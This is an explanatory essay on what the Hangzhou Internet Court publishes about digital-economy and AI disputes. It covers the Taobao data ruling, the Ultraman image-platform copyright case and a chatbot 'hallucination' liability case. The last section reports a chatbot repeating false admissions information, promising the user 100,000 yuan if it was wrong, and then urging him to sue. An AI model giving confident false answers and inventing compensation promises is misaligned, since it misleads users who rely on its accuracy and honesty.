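# What the Hangzhou Internet Court publishes on digital-economy and AI disputes, and what weight it carries

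## The court and its publications

The Hangzhou Internet Court, which opened on 18 August 2017, was China's first court for disputes that arise online. It sits in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province and the home of the e-commerce group Alibaba. Parties file, argue and receive judgment over the internet. The court's judges also choose judgments they consider instructive, shorten them, add a paragraph on the lesson, and release the result to the press and the public. People outside Hangzhou read the releases on generative AI because Chinese statutes leave the question of liability in that area largely open.

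### Origins and place among the courts

The court grew out of an experiment that began in April 2015, when the Zhejiang High People's Court had some of the courts below it try e-commerce disputes online, according to a Supreme People's Court white paper that China Justice Observer carries as *Chinese Courts and Internet Judiciary* (2019). In a profile of the judge Sha Li, the reporter 高 (2022) describes the problem behind the experiment, which was that buyers and sellers lived far apart and defendants routinely objected that the claimant had sued in the wrong place. Three basic-level courts and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court took part. In 2017 the authorities turned the Hangzhou Railway Transport Court, which had handled disputes about trains and passengers, into the internet court.

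The Hangzhou Internet Court is a basic-level court, the lowest of China's four tiers. It hears cases at first instance, and a party who loses can appeal to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court. In September 2018 the Supreme People's Court listed eleven kinds of dispute for it and two new internet courts in Beijing and Guangzhou to hear. The list included online shopping, online services, small loans, copyright, domain names, torts committed online and liability for defective goods bought online.

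By 31 October 2019 the three internet courts had accepted 118,764 cases and concluded 88,401, in 38 days on average. The Supreme People's Court reported that the parties accepted 98 per cent of first-instance judgments, so higher courts have reviewed few of the judgments that an internet court can choose to publish.

### The forms of release

A typical case (典型案例) is a decided case that a court summarises and publishes as an example; it does not bind other courts. A trial white paper (审判白皮书) is a court's report on its caseload in one field over a period, usually with statistics, problems the judges noticed and advice. At a press briefing, officials present a judgment or a set of figures to journalists. Courts often combine these formats. *AI-related court cases surge in Beijing* (Cao, 2025) reports that on 10 September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court published eight typical cases on AI and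 had an official describe the growth of such cases to reporters.

Officials also speak at conferences, and newspapers then report their remarks as the court's position. Wang Yan, deputy head of the Hangzhou court's political department, joined a panel at the China Internet Conference on 9 July 2026. According to *从“AI偷脸”到“大模型虚假输出”，司法如何追赶技术狂奔的速度？* (2026), a report in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, Wang said that a company offering an AI service is not liable if it has met its duty of care (the precautions the law expects of it), but that it cannot excuse itself by calling the technology uncontrollable or unpredictable. Wang also said that users have to answer for improper inputs and leading questions. These remarks are a useful sign of how the court thinks but weak evidence of how it decides, because, as reported, they come with no Hangzhou judgment to check them against.

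A typical-case entry follows a fixed pattern. For example, each case in the Beijing Internet Court's (北京互联网法院) batch, *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), has three headings, with the result and the reasoning together under the second.

- **Facts (基本案情).** In the fifth case a user, Tang, had posted a comment of some two hundred characters about summer jobs and driving lessons. The platform's software classed it as unlabelled AI text. The platform hid the post and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang complained without success, then sued for breach of contract.
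- **Result and reasoning (裁判结果).** The judges accepted that the platform could screen posts for AI text. Normally, they reasoned, a user should produce drafts or source files to prove human authorship, but nobody keeps drafts of an offhand comment. The platform controlled the detection tool and judged its output, so the platform had to explain the finding. It offered only the algorithm's registration details, whose connection with the dispute the judges could not confirm. They ordered it to restore the post and delete the record of the violation. The platform appealed, then withdrew the appeal.
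- **Statement of significance (典型意义).** Here the court presents the case as an exploration of rules for labelling and detecting AI content. It endorses platforms' use of detection algorithms and describes a "moderate" duty to explain automated decisions about text written on the spot.

The statement of significance, which comes last, deserves the most caution. The court writes it for the public after the judge has written the reasoning, and nobody can appeal against it, whereas the reasoning settles a dispute between two parties who can appeal against the outcome. In Tang's case the statement stays close to the reasoning, but it still turns a finding that one platform failed to explain one decision into a standard for platforms in general. Entries also leave out most names and compress the evidence heavily, so a reader who wants to know how far a ruling depended on its facts needs the full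 judgment.

### What the court has published

The earliest figures concern copyright. *中国インターネット法院の現状と知財案件動向調査* (2021), a law firm's survey of China's internet courts commissioned by JETRO, Japan's trade-promotion body, records 2,736 disputes over the online transmission of works between May 2017 and April 2018, and 90 other online copyright disputes. The transmission disputes made up 83 per cent of the court's intellectual-property cases.

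The court then issued a white paper covering e-commerce in 2018. China Daily's *Zhejiang* (2019), a short notice dated 4 April 2019, reports that the court released it with a series of typical cases, many of them on intellectual property, and hoped to make online traders more careful about other people's rights. JETRO, citing a page the court posted in March 2019, gives a total of 2,099 e-commerce cases for 2018: 1,181 claims over defective products (more than half), 475 cases over online service contracts and 443 over purchase contracts. Neither account mentions AI.

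AI does figure in the court's review of its 2023 copyright cases, an article in the journal *China Copyright* by five of the court's judges, including Sha Li. In *2023年杭州互联网法院版权典型案例及评析*, 张, 卢 and colleagues (2024) report that the court received 2,311 copyright cases in 2023 and concluded 2,196. They present a selection with commentary, and name virtual humans, AI, digital collectibles and online culture as the areas in which the court had handled copyright cases with particular care. Their keywords are unfair competition, punitive damages and infringement disputes, so AI was probably not the main subject of this general copyright review.

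| Date | Release | Field | Cases | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Caseload figures, May 2017 to April 2018 | Online copyright | 2,826 received | No |
| March–April 2019 | White paper on e-commerce in 2018, with typical cases | E-commerce, intellectual property | 2,099 received; number of typical cases not reported | None reported |
| 2024 | Typical copyright cases of 2023, with commentary | Copyright | Selection from 2,196 concluded | Yes, among other subjects |
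| 2025 | The Ultraman case | Copyright; an image-generation platform | 1 | Yes |
| 2026 | The "AI hallucination" case | Liability for false chatbot output | 1 | Yes |

The list is probably incomplete, and may well omit typical cases on data, algorithms or personal information. It contains occasional papers on single fields but no yearly white paper. JETRO had the same impression in March 2021, when it found caseload figures from Hangzhou for copyright and e-commerce only. By then, the Beijing court had issued a white paper on its whole first year, with a breakdown of every kind of case it received. The Guangzhou court has since started a yearly book. *云端司法护航8年* (吴, 2026) dates the first volume to August 2025 and the second to a year later.

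The gap makes it hard to tell how much of the Hangzhou court's work concerns AI. Copyright is the only field in the table with two data points, 2,826 cases in the year to April 2018 and 2,311 in 2023. These are too few and too far apart to show a trend, and AI cases are not counted separately.

Figures that officials give to the press are not a safe substitute. At the July 2026 panel, 每日经济新闻 reported about 700 AI cases at the Guangzhou court over three years. Two months later, 吴 reported that the same court had concluded 712 copyright cases over AI-generated content in 2025 alone. The two counts may use different definitions, but there is no way to tell without a published series.

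### One case at a time, or eight together

Hangzhou's two best-known AI releases each cover one judgment. The Ultraman case concerned a platform whose users generated pictures of the Japanese superhero, and the "AI hallucination" case concerned a chatbot that gave a user false information. Beijing put eight judgments into one document under the same headings. A single-case announcement draws attention to one holding, and usually to the claim that it is the first of its kind. Readers of Beijing's document can at least see what sort of AI dispute reaches the court and how the same judges treat different defendants.

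Five of the eight Beijing cases are about a person's face, voice, name or personal information. Two are about copyright and one, Tang's, is about a contract. The claimant won at least something in all eight, but that surely reflects how the cases were selected, so it doesn't show that people who sue over AI in Beijing usually win. Some entries do show limits on liability. In one, a software firm had used a voice actor's recordings to build a text-to-speech product, and the judges held two of the five defendants liable for damages and found the other three not at fault.

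The entries also record what happened after judgment. In five of the eight cases nobody appealed, and in two the defendant appealed and then withdrew. Only one, a dispute over virtual humans, was decided on appeal, and the higher court upheld the ruling. In three entries the Beijing Internet Court (北京互联网法院) lists honours that the judgment had already received, including selection by the Supreme People's Court, so those cases were well known before September 2025.

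### Two digital-economy cases

The ruling that did most to establish the Hangzhou court's name in data law dates from 2018. The case number is (2017) Zhe 8601 Min Chu 4034, where "Zhe" stands for Zhejiang and "Min Chu" for a civil case at first instance. The claimant was Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. It recorded what users browsed, searched for, saved and bought, stripped out identifying details, and processed the rest into trend charts and rankings that it sold to merchants as "Business Advisor". The defendant ran a service through which people could log in remotely to the computers of paying subscribers and read the data there. 段, 周 and 何 (2018), in *谁的大数据？*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, set out the three layers into which the court divided the data:

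- **User information**, which people supply or generate by their behaviour. A single user has no property interest in it.
- **Raw network data**, the digital record of that information. The user keeps control through consent, and the platform may use the data only as agreed with the user.
- **The data product**, derived from the raw data by analysis. The platform has an independent property interest in it.

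The court recognised Taobao's interest in the product because the platform had put a great deal of intellectual labour into it and because, after processing, it no longer corresponded directly to any user's information. The judges first had to establish that Taobao had collected the data lawfully. They held that browsing traces are not personal information because they do not identify a person, but that a platform should still handle them by analogy with the rules for personal information, since they can involve privacy and merchants' business secrets. Once Taobao had anonymised the data, it could publish them without fresh consent.

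The court held that the defendant had breached accepted business ethics and owed two million yuan for unfair competition, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling. The ruling protected Taobao against a competitor's conduct but did not give it ownership of the data enforceable against everyone. In June 2025, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court (2025) included a later trade-secret dispute over the same product, "Business Advisor", in its published typical cases.

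Virtual humans, the other subject, are computer-generated figures that present, sing or advertise. In 2023 the Hangzhou court ruled on a case about one called Ada. The company that created Ada had animated the figure with the recorded movements of a real performer, and another company reused videos of Ada in its own advertising. The court took a rather conventional approach, looking to the people who had made and moved the figure. It treated Ada's appearance as a work of art protected by copyright, and held that Ada could not own rights as an author or performer because Ada is not a person. The performance was the human performer's, and the rights in it belonged to the company that employed her.

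The Beijing Internet Court ruled similarly on the appearance of virtual humans in the case that went to appeal. A former employee of one of the joint producers had sold digital models of two virtual humans on a website for such models. The judges found that the design team's choices of line, colour and form made the figures works of art, and they ordered the seller to pay. They considered the website's type of service, how far its operator had intervened in the content and whether it profited directly, and did not hold the website liable. The court adds that a virtual human may carry several kinds of rights and that this ruling covers only the artistic one.

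### The change of November 2025

Copyright supplied the 2023 review and the Ultraman case, and copyright is what the court has now lost. On 10 October 2025 the Supreme People's Court issued new rules on the internet courts' jurisdiction, in force from 1 November. They added four kinds of dispute to the work of the three courts, as 环球网's *最高人民法院:调整完善互联网法院案件管辖范围* sets out:

- ownership, infringement and contracts concerning online data;
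- online personal information and privacy;
- ownership, infringement and contracts concerning virtual property, such as game items;
- unfair competition online.

In exchange, the Supreme People's Court removed five kinds of dispute from the internet courts' jurisdiction. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction Over AI Copyright* (2025) names two of them: disputes over works first published online and over infringement of works published or disseminated online. 吴 adds disputes over loan contracts that borrowers conclude online with financial institutions.

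The stated aim, according to China Daily's *New regulation adjusts jurisdiction of internet courts* (2025), was to have the internet courts concentrate on new and complex cases closely tied to the digital economy and leave ordinary online disputes to ordinary courts. The announcement also refers to cases whose rulings matter as rules, which comes close to an instruction to produce judgments worth publishing. Leaving cases to ordinary courts makes sense for loans and the many routine suits over copied photographs, but it fits AI copyright less well because the questions there are hardly routine.

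The four additions do not include a separate category for AI, so the legal basis of a claim decides which court hears it. A company that accuses a competitor of scraping its data to train a model has a data claim or an unfair-competition claim, and the internet court will hear it. Some face-swapping disputes also go to the internet courts. In the fourth Beijing case, a video blogger sued an app company that had turned her videos into face-swap templates. She lost her portrait-right claim because the templates no longer showed her face, but won her personal-information claim because the company had processed her face without consent in order to remove it. The rules now expressly assign personal-information claims like hers to the internet courts. It will be harder to determine which court should hear suits that plead copyright and unfair competition together.

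The Hangzhou court can still publish copyright judgments from earlier years, but it will run out of new ones. If the owner of a cartoon character sued an image platform for copyright infringement in Hangzhou today, the case would start in a different court. The Hangzhou court's next releases on AI are therefore likely to concern data, personal information and competition between companies. The Beijing court, under the same rules, has already organized its judges to match this change. 人民法院报's *以“首善担当”回应“国之大者* (2026) describes one division for unfair competition and a separate team for data rights.

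## The Ultraman case and the liability of AI image platforms

The Hangzhou court's best-known copyright release comes from a field over which it has since lost jurisdiction. On 10 February 2025 the court announced a judgment against a company whose users made pictures of Ultraman. The claimant, Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development, held the exclusive licence for the character's image in China. The defendant, Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, ran a platform whose Chinese name translates as "Tentacle AI", according to YaoWang Law Offices' *Landmark Ruling On AI-Generated Content And Copyright Infringement In China* (2025). The claimant had won a similar suit in Guangzhou on 8 February 2024 and filed the Hangzhou suit twelve days later.

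### How the platform worked

The platform offered general image models, known as base models, and a tool for training LoRA models. A LoRA model is a small add-on, trained on a few images, that makes a larger image model reproduce a character or style. Lou (2025), in *Develop-Fair Use for Artificial Intelligence*, compares it to a plug-in: the training changes only a small set of parameters, and after that the pictures keep to the same style. On this platform the process ran as follows:

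1. A user uploaded pictures of Ultraman, picked a base model, adjusted some settings and started the training.
2. The user saved the resulting LoRA model or published it, with a cover picture and samples that showed the character.
3. Other users typed a prompt, picked a base model, added the Ultraman LoRA model and received pictures that closely resembled Ultraman. They could download these, publish them or share them by link.

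Users could also skip the training and upload an Ultraman picture with a prompt. The platform's home page displayed Ultraman pictures and LoRA models under "Recommendations" and "IP Works". The company earned money from memberships and points, and rewarded users who published models or invited friends.

### The claim and the orders

The claimant asked for 300,000 yuan and, according to the law firm CMS, for orders that the platform stop offering training for Ultraman models, delete all related models, images and data, and block the character's name as a keyword. The company replied that it had only integrated other people's open-source models and had supplied no training pictures. It relied on the "safe harbour" rule, which protects a host that removes infringing material when notified, provided that it neither knew nor should have known of the infringement earlier.

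On 25 September 2024 the court found the company liable for contributory infringement, meaning that it had helped its users to infringe. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, report that the court ordered the company to delete the infringing pictures and LoRA models, stop offering those models, take effective measures against further infringement, and pay 30,000 yuan for losses and costs combined, a tenth of the sum claimed. The court refused to order the company to delete everything connected with Ultraman. Although the claimant had won, it appealed because it also wanted a ruling on unfair competition. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court dismissed the appeal on 30 December 2024.

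### Why the platform was liable

The claimant had sued over the right to disseminate works through information networks, which is roughly the right to put them online for the public. The judges held that the users, not the company, had disseminated the pictures. Users uploaded the pictures, gave the commands and decided what to publish, and no evidence showed that the company had acted jointly with them. The company could therefore be liable only for its part in what the users did.

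That required fault. According to Ran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *China GenAI Litigation Update*, the court accepted that a service provider cannot fully control what its models produce or what users feed into them, and that it has no general obligation to screen content in advance. The judges then asked whether this company should have known about these infringements. They relied on four groups of facts:

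- **The business.** The company had adapted open-source models for consumers and profited from what those consumers made. The judges expected it to understand how people used its service better than the developer of an open-source model would.
- **The visibility of the infringement.** Ultraman is famous, and infringing pictures appeared on the home page, in the categories and on the covers of the LoRA models.
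- **The stability of the output.** Image generators normally give random results, which a platform can hardly foresee. The Ultraman LoRA model produced the character's features reliably, and any number of users could apply it again.
- **The missing precautions.** The user agreement announced that the company would not review uploads. After the claimant sued, the company blocked Ultraman content and began checking for intellectual-property problems, from which the judges concluded that it could have done so earlier.

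The home page placement is the strongest of these facts, since a company can hardly claim not to know what it recommends to visitors. The stability argument matters more for other companies because it applies to any platform that lets people publish a LoRA model of a recognisable character, whether or not the model reaches the home page.

The court asked for measures in keeping with the technology available at the time of the infringement, but did not draw up a checklist. The law firm Hogan Lovells, whose account covers both the original ruling and the appeal, adds that the evidence did not clearly show that the site had a prominent complaints channel. The appeal judges mentioned reasonable terms of use, guidance for users and effective monitoring.

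The unfair-competition claim failed in both courts. The Hangzhou Internet Court saw no need to decide it because copyright law had already given the claimant a remedy. On appeal, the claimant cited 18 pictures and models that somewhat resembled Ultraman, but the intermediate court held that this complaint also rested on copyright and that the Anti-Unfair Competition Law should not be used to judge the same conduct twice. It also found no bad faith, because the platform produced Ultraman only when users supplied Ultraman material. The first court counted the measures the company took after being sued against it, as proof of what it could have done, while the appeal court counted them in its favour, as a sign of good intentions. The two findings are compatible, since one concerns ability and the other motive, but they would make it hard for a company's lawyers to decide how much to publicise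 such measures.

### What the court said about training

The passage that has attracted the most attention abroad concerns fair use, meaning use of a work that needs no permission. 蔡 and 邱 (2026) quote it at length in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*. The judges reasoned that generative AI in principle trains on earlier works to learn their ideas, features and style and to extract patterns from them, and that it keeps the works only temporarily and does not show them to the public. Such use may count as fair use if there is no evidence that the AI is meant to use the work's original expression, or that the training has affected the normal use of the work or unreasonably harmed the copyright owner.

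Lawyers disagree about whether the court ruled that training on data is fair use. CMS calls the case China's first judgment to that effect. Ran and colleagues write that no Chinese court has directly decided the point. They say the judges mentioned fair use only to explain why they would not order the deletion of all Ultraman material, since some users might keep such pictures for private study or enjoyment and the rights-holder might use the platform too. In Hogan Lovells' summary, the remark concerns AI-generated images, not training.

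The quoted text shows that the judges had training in mind, but Ran and colleagues make the stronger argument about how much weight it carries. Nobody had shown that the company trained a base model on Ultraman, and Lou notes that the company had not even invoked fair use. The intermediate court expressly declined to comment. The legal basis is also shaky. Article 24 of the Copyright Law, the fair-use article, permits use only in listed situations, and only if the use neither interferes with the normal exploitation of the work nor unreasonably harms its owner. The Hangzhou judges considered harm without first asking whether training was on the list, and 蔡 and 邱 argue that it fits none of the listed situations.

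The passage would in any case offer little defence for the LoRA models in this dispute, because users train these add-ons on pictures of one character specifically to reproduce the original expression. The court ordered the company to delete those models along with the pictures.

### The release as a publication

China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* gives a long English version of the February 2025 release. It covers the facts, both sides' arguments, the reasoning on fault and the award of 30,000 yuan. It omits any discussion of training or fair use, the refusal to order wholesale deletion, the appeal and any statement of significance. Either the court or the translator may have made these cuts. Its readers see the case as a plain warning to platforms, although the claimant was awarded only a tenth of the money it sought and lost on both unfair competition and wholesale deletion.

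The release also withheld the parties' names, and the American lawyer who wrote the English version wrongly guessed that the claimant was Tsuburaya Productions. It was the Shanghai licensee. Readers of the English version would therefore miss that the same licensee brought both Ultraman suits and was building up a line of rulings.

Accounts of the judgment show more clearly how the court tried to balance the interests of rights-holders and the AI industry. CMS reports that the court divided generative AI into four stages: data input, training, content generation and use of that content. It favoured a lenient standard for the first two, so as not to hold the technology back, and a stricter one for the last two. The company was held liable under the stricter standard. The lenient standard helped to defeat one overbroad request, but this made little difference to the claimant because the company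 had not itself trained anything on Ultraman.

Commentators have also overstated the ruling's novelty. YaoWang Law Offices calls it China's first ruling on AI platforms' liability for copyright infringement, but the Guangzhou court had decided that issue seven months earlier. The lawyers Song and Wang make the narrower and more accurate claim that this was the first Chinese case to hold a generative-AI platform liable as a contributor.

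### Guangzhou and Shanghai

In the Guangzhou case, the defendant's website passed prompts to another company's image model, with no LoRA model or uploaded pictures involved. Asking for Ultraman by name was enough to produce pictures of him. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* points out that the claimant typed the prompts itself. The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled just over a month after the claimant filed, holding that the website had itself copied and adapted the character. It also found that the company had breached its duty of care because it had no complaints mechanism, did not warn users against infringement and did not label its pictures as AI output. The court took these duties from the Interim Measures, China's 2023 regulation on generative AI services. It ordered the company to filter keywords and pay 10,000 yuan.

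The Shanghai case resembles Hangzhou's much more closely. A user named Li captured more than twenty pictures of Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, trained two LoRA models on them, and published and sold the models on an AI image platform. On 3 November 2025 the Jinshan District People's Court held Li liable and cleared the platform. Li had to pay 50,000 yuan, according to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court upheld the result on 29 April 2026.

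| | Guangzhou | Hangzhou | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| First instance | 8 February 2024 | 25 September 2024 | 3 November 2025 |
| Appeal | None reported | Dismissed, 30 December 2024 | Result upheld, 29 April 2026 |
| How the character got in | A prompt to an outside model | Users' pictures and LoRA models | One user's pictures and LoRA models |
| Platform | Liable for its own copying and adaptation | Liable for helping users | Not liable |
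| Award | 10,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan | 50,000 yuan, against the user |

The Hangzhou and Shanghai rulings differ mostly because the facts differed. Both courts asked whether the platform had been at fault. The Shanghai platform had warned its users, provided a way to report models and reviewed models before publication, and it removed Li's models promptly when the owner complained. According to the case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, it also passed the complaint on to Li and updated its screening. The Hangzhou platform had disclaimed all review and put Ultraman on its home page.

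Part of the difference between the Hangzhou and Shanghai rulings is legal, and it has grown since the appeal. The Hangzhou court thought that a LoRA model's reliable output made infringement easier to foresee. The Shanghai appeal judges, whose reasoning 蔡 and 邱 report, stressed that a trained model does not necessarily reproduce the works it was trained on. They held that feeding pictures into a LoRA model infringes the reproduction right only once the model produces something substantially similar. They also thought that recognising the similarity to Medusa took considerable judgment, so the infringement was not obvious to a platform paying ordinary attention. That is partly because Medusa is less famous than Ultraman, but the Shanghai judges also seem to expect less vigilance from platforms than the Hangzhou judges did.

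The legal difference between the Guangzhou and Hangzhou judgments is larger. Ran and colleagues read the Guangzhou judgment as imposing strict liability, so that the website infringed because its output matched the character, and fault affected only the damages. The Hangzhou court required fault for any liability. The facts explain part of this difference, since no user in the Guangzhou case had supplied pictures of Ultraman, which left nobody but the company to treat as the source. But under Hangzhou's approach, the Guangzhou judges would first have had to decide whether the company should have known what its supplier's model could generate.

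The Jinshan court has since publicised a simplified account of its own ruling. At a press conference on 13 November 2026, reported in 上观新闻's *AI侵权怎么判？金山发布白皮书* (2026), a judge of that court explained the case only by the safe harbour rule, under which a platform that removes infringing content promptly on notice owes no damages. Under that rule alone, the Hangzhou company might also have avoided damages, since it blocked Ultraman content once it learned of the suit. The appeal judgment is more demanding, because the judges also considered how obvious the infringement was and what the platform had done beforehand.

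### Objections to the duty of care

Hogan Lovells objects that the Hangzhou court did not divide responsibility among the platform, the developer of the tool, the suppliers of training data and the users. Chinese courts have sometimes given users the copyright in AI pictures to which they contributed enough. The firm argues that it would be unreasonable to let deeply involved users own the pictures while platforms bear most of the liability for them. In fairness to the court, it did treat the users as the people who infringed, but the claimant had sued only the platform, so there was no other defendant to share the liability.

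The legal scholar 徐 (2025) argues in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* that damages should be modest because service providers are merely negligent when their systems generate infringing content, and because the harm arises in an exchange with one user and so usually spreads little. The 30,000 yuan award fits that view, but the point about limited spread is less convincing for a published LoRA model, which strangers can use repeatedly.

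A harder objection is that the court said platforms need not screen everything in advance, then faulted one for failing to prevent infringement. A company may learn only in court which infringements it should have noticed. To reduce this uncertainty, 熊 (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, proposes treating AI platforms like hosts that store users' files. They would keep the system of notice and removal, but would also have to adjust a model when particular prompts reliably reproduce infringing content, which a platform can test for. The Hangzhou ruling is defensible on similar grounds, because the pictures were on the company's own pages and the company was able to block them soon after the claimant sued. For a platform with fewer infringing pictures on its home page and a lesser-known character, the Shanghai judgment is a better guide to which precautions are enough, although those precautions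 included reviewing models before publication, which the Hangzhou court had said platforms do not generally have to do.

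## The "AI hallucination" case and the liability of chatbot providers

In the Ultraman case, the platform had to answer for pictures its users made. In the court's other well-known AI case, a user sued a chatbot provider after receiving a false answer from the chatbot. Engineers use the term "hallucination" for false content that a language model generates as if it were fact. According to Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, the Hangzhou court published the judgment as a typical case on 29 December 2025.

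### The conversation and the lawsuit

The user, Liang, signed up for a general-purpose chatbot app in March 2025. On 29 June he asked it about applying to a university, which Xinhua's *AI提供的信息不靠谱，开发者要担责吗* (2026) describes as a vocational college in Yunnan. The reply contained false information about a campus, and Liang objected that no such campus existed. The chatbot repeated the information and added that he would receive 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. When he pasted in admissions details from the university's website, the next reply admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

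He did so on 25 July and claimed 9,999 yuan. He argued that the answer had misled him and that the company had promised to pay. The company replied that generated text could not express its intentions, that it had taken proper care, and that Liang had lost nothing. The judges dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

Lawyers disagree about the date of the judgment. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG puts it in January 2026, while CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) gives December 2025. The court must have ruled by the middle of December at the latest, because the title of the notice it posted on WeChat on 29 December already describes the first-instance judgment as having taken legal effect, which happens only after the fifteen-day appeal period ends. The January date probably comes from a second round of publicity. On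 27 January, 杭州日报's *如果生成内容有误,我将赔偿您10万元”,全国首例因“AI幻觉”引发的侵权案在杭州宣判* (2026), crediting the Supreme People's Court, reported that the Hangzhou court had ruled "recently".

The court had not published the full judgment by 12 January 2026 (宋 and 王, 2026, *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*). The fullest account of the reasoning is in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), an article in the Supreme People's Court's newspaper, 人民法院报.

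### The promise of 100,000 yuan

Under Chinese law, a binding promise requires a declaration of intent. The Civil Code lets three kinds of party make one: natural persons, legal persons such as companies, and unincorporated organisations. An AI system is none of these, so the judges held that it could not promise anything on its own account. This holding applies to every AI system in China until the legislature changes the Code.

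It did not settle the case, because companies bind themselves through machines all the time, for instance when a website accepts an order. The judges gave four reasons why this company was not bound:

- An AI, having no legal personality, cannot be the company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company had not used the model as a tool for setting or conveying its own intentions.
- Neither common opinion nor commercial custom made it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
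- Nothing showed that the company had ever indicated it would be bound by the chatbot's output.

Only the first reason is general. The others would apply quite differently if a shop's own sales chatbot had offered a customer a refund. The shop uses the chatbot to deal with customers on its behalf, so customers have good reason to take its answers seriously. A judge told 环球网 that output from AI customer service may still bind the provider where users can reasonably trust it. In Canada, a court made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had described wrongly. The judge, quoted in GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises*, saw no difference between information on "a static page" and information from a chatbot. A Hangzhou court would probably hold a shop to an ordinary refund offer. If the shop's chatbot offered 100,000 yuan for one wrong answer, the customer might still fail to show reasonable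 reliance because the offer is so strange.

### A service, not a product

Under Chinese law a producer is liable for the damage a defective product causes, even if the producer was not careless. Liang would not have had to show that the company had done anything wrong under that rule, but the judges held that it did not apply. Article 2 of the Interim Measures, the 2023 regulation, treats generative AI as a service, and the judges found that the chatbot was not a "product" under the Product Quality Law. They therefore applied the general rule of fault liability in Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code.

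They gave four reasons against strict liability. A chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable standard for inspecting it. The information it generates is not normally highly dangerous. The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control that information. Finally, strict liability might burden providers unduly and hold back the industry.

The last of these is a reason to want the result, but it does little to define a product. The first is better, but it applies more narrowly than the headline "service, not product" suggests. Dai and colleagues compare the ruling with a case from Huaihua, in Hunan, about a car's automatic emergency braking. The manual warned that the system only assisted the driver, but the court held that the system was less safe than consumers could reasonably expect and treated it as a defective product. The Supreme People's Court has since added that case to its national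 case database. Product liability thus covers software built into a car but not a chatbot, and a disclaimer helped the chatbot company but not the car seller. Lawyers whom Xinhua interviewed also thought it mattered that Liang had used a general-purpose app, not a robot running AI software or a more accurate tool for one industry.

The Hangzhou judges' first reason would hardly protect a specialised tool such as one for legal research, because it has a specific purpose and users can check whether its quotations exist. In *When the Tool Breaks*, Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) describe an American appeal in which a lawyer lost the brief and the fee after admitting that Thomson Reuters's research tool CoCounsel had fabricated quotations. Thomson Reuters had advertised the tool as reliable, yet nobody made the company a party to any proceeding. They propose a doctrine of "architectural defect"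 to deal with such vendors. The American scholar Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and regards product liability as one of the most promising ways to deal with harm from AI generally.

Xiao Wan (肖芄), who heads the court's cross-border trade division and has explained the case to the press, argued against the product-liability view in 人民法院报. Xiao says that traditional products have fixed forms, functions and ranges of risk, whereas a chatbot generates each answer afresh and nobody can fully reproduce it. Xiao also warns that strict liability at this early stage could have a "chilling effect" on innovation. The reproducibility argument is weaker than it sounds, because testers can measure how often a chatbot is wrong even if they cannot predict a single answer. Xinhua cites a Tsinghua University team that found error rates above 19 per cent in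 several popular models on a test of factual hallucination in February 2025. Nobody has agreed on the error rate at which a chatbot becomes defective.

Cheng Xiao, who supports the outcome, disputes the judges' third reason, lack of control. He argues in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (2026) that providers do control accuracy, because they choose and label the training data and design the algorithm and the model. He concludes that a chatbot's output is the provider's own act, and that a provider cannot present itself as a mere host of other people's content. A Munich court took a similar view in June 2026, when it ruled that Google can be directly liable for false AI summaries (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026). Cheng still makes liability depend on fault, because providers cannot control output completely. The Supreme People's Court has since sided with Hangzhou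 on this question in its Opinion on AI disputes of 7 September 2026, according to the law professor Shen Weixing in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026).

### What counted as enough care

Liang complained of purely economic loss and had not suffered an injury to his body, property or reputation, so the judges would not infer from the loss itself that the company had acted unlawfully. They asked whether the company had breached a duty of care and distinguished three duties.

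The strictest duty concerns toxic, harmful or illegal content, which a provider must screen out. Cheng, commenting on the case in 人民法院报, calls this an obligation of result, meaning that the provider is at fault once prohibited content appears. False information about a campus is not prohibited content. For ordinary inaccuracies, Article 4(5) of the Interim Measures requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but not to guarantee it. The judges thought that current technology could not check every answer to every possible question.

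A provider must also tell users prominently that answers may be wrong. For professional questions that bear on personal safety or property, it must give an explicit warning at the right moment. Lastly, it must use the technical measures common in the industry to make its answers reliable.

The company satisfied the court with these precautions:

- notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places on the chat screen, including one telling users that the content was for reference only and needed careful checking;
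- retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant documents and the model bases its answer on them;
- the filings and security assessments that the state requires for such models;
- several layers of safeguards for security and reliability.

Other providers can copy most of this list cheaply, but it is also the part of the ruling most open to criticism. 宋 and 王 describe the required reliability as the market average, so if every company tolerates the same rate of error, every company meets the standard. Cheng instead asks whether the provider could have prevented the false output with the technology available at the time. The two tests can give different results when an effective technique exists but most companies have not adopted it. For example, Cheng would find a provider negligent if its chatbot searched the web and then cited a web address that does not exist.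 Under the market-average standard, the answer might depend on whether the provider's competitors check their links.

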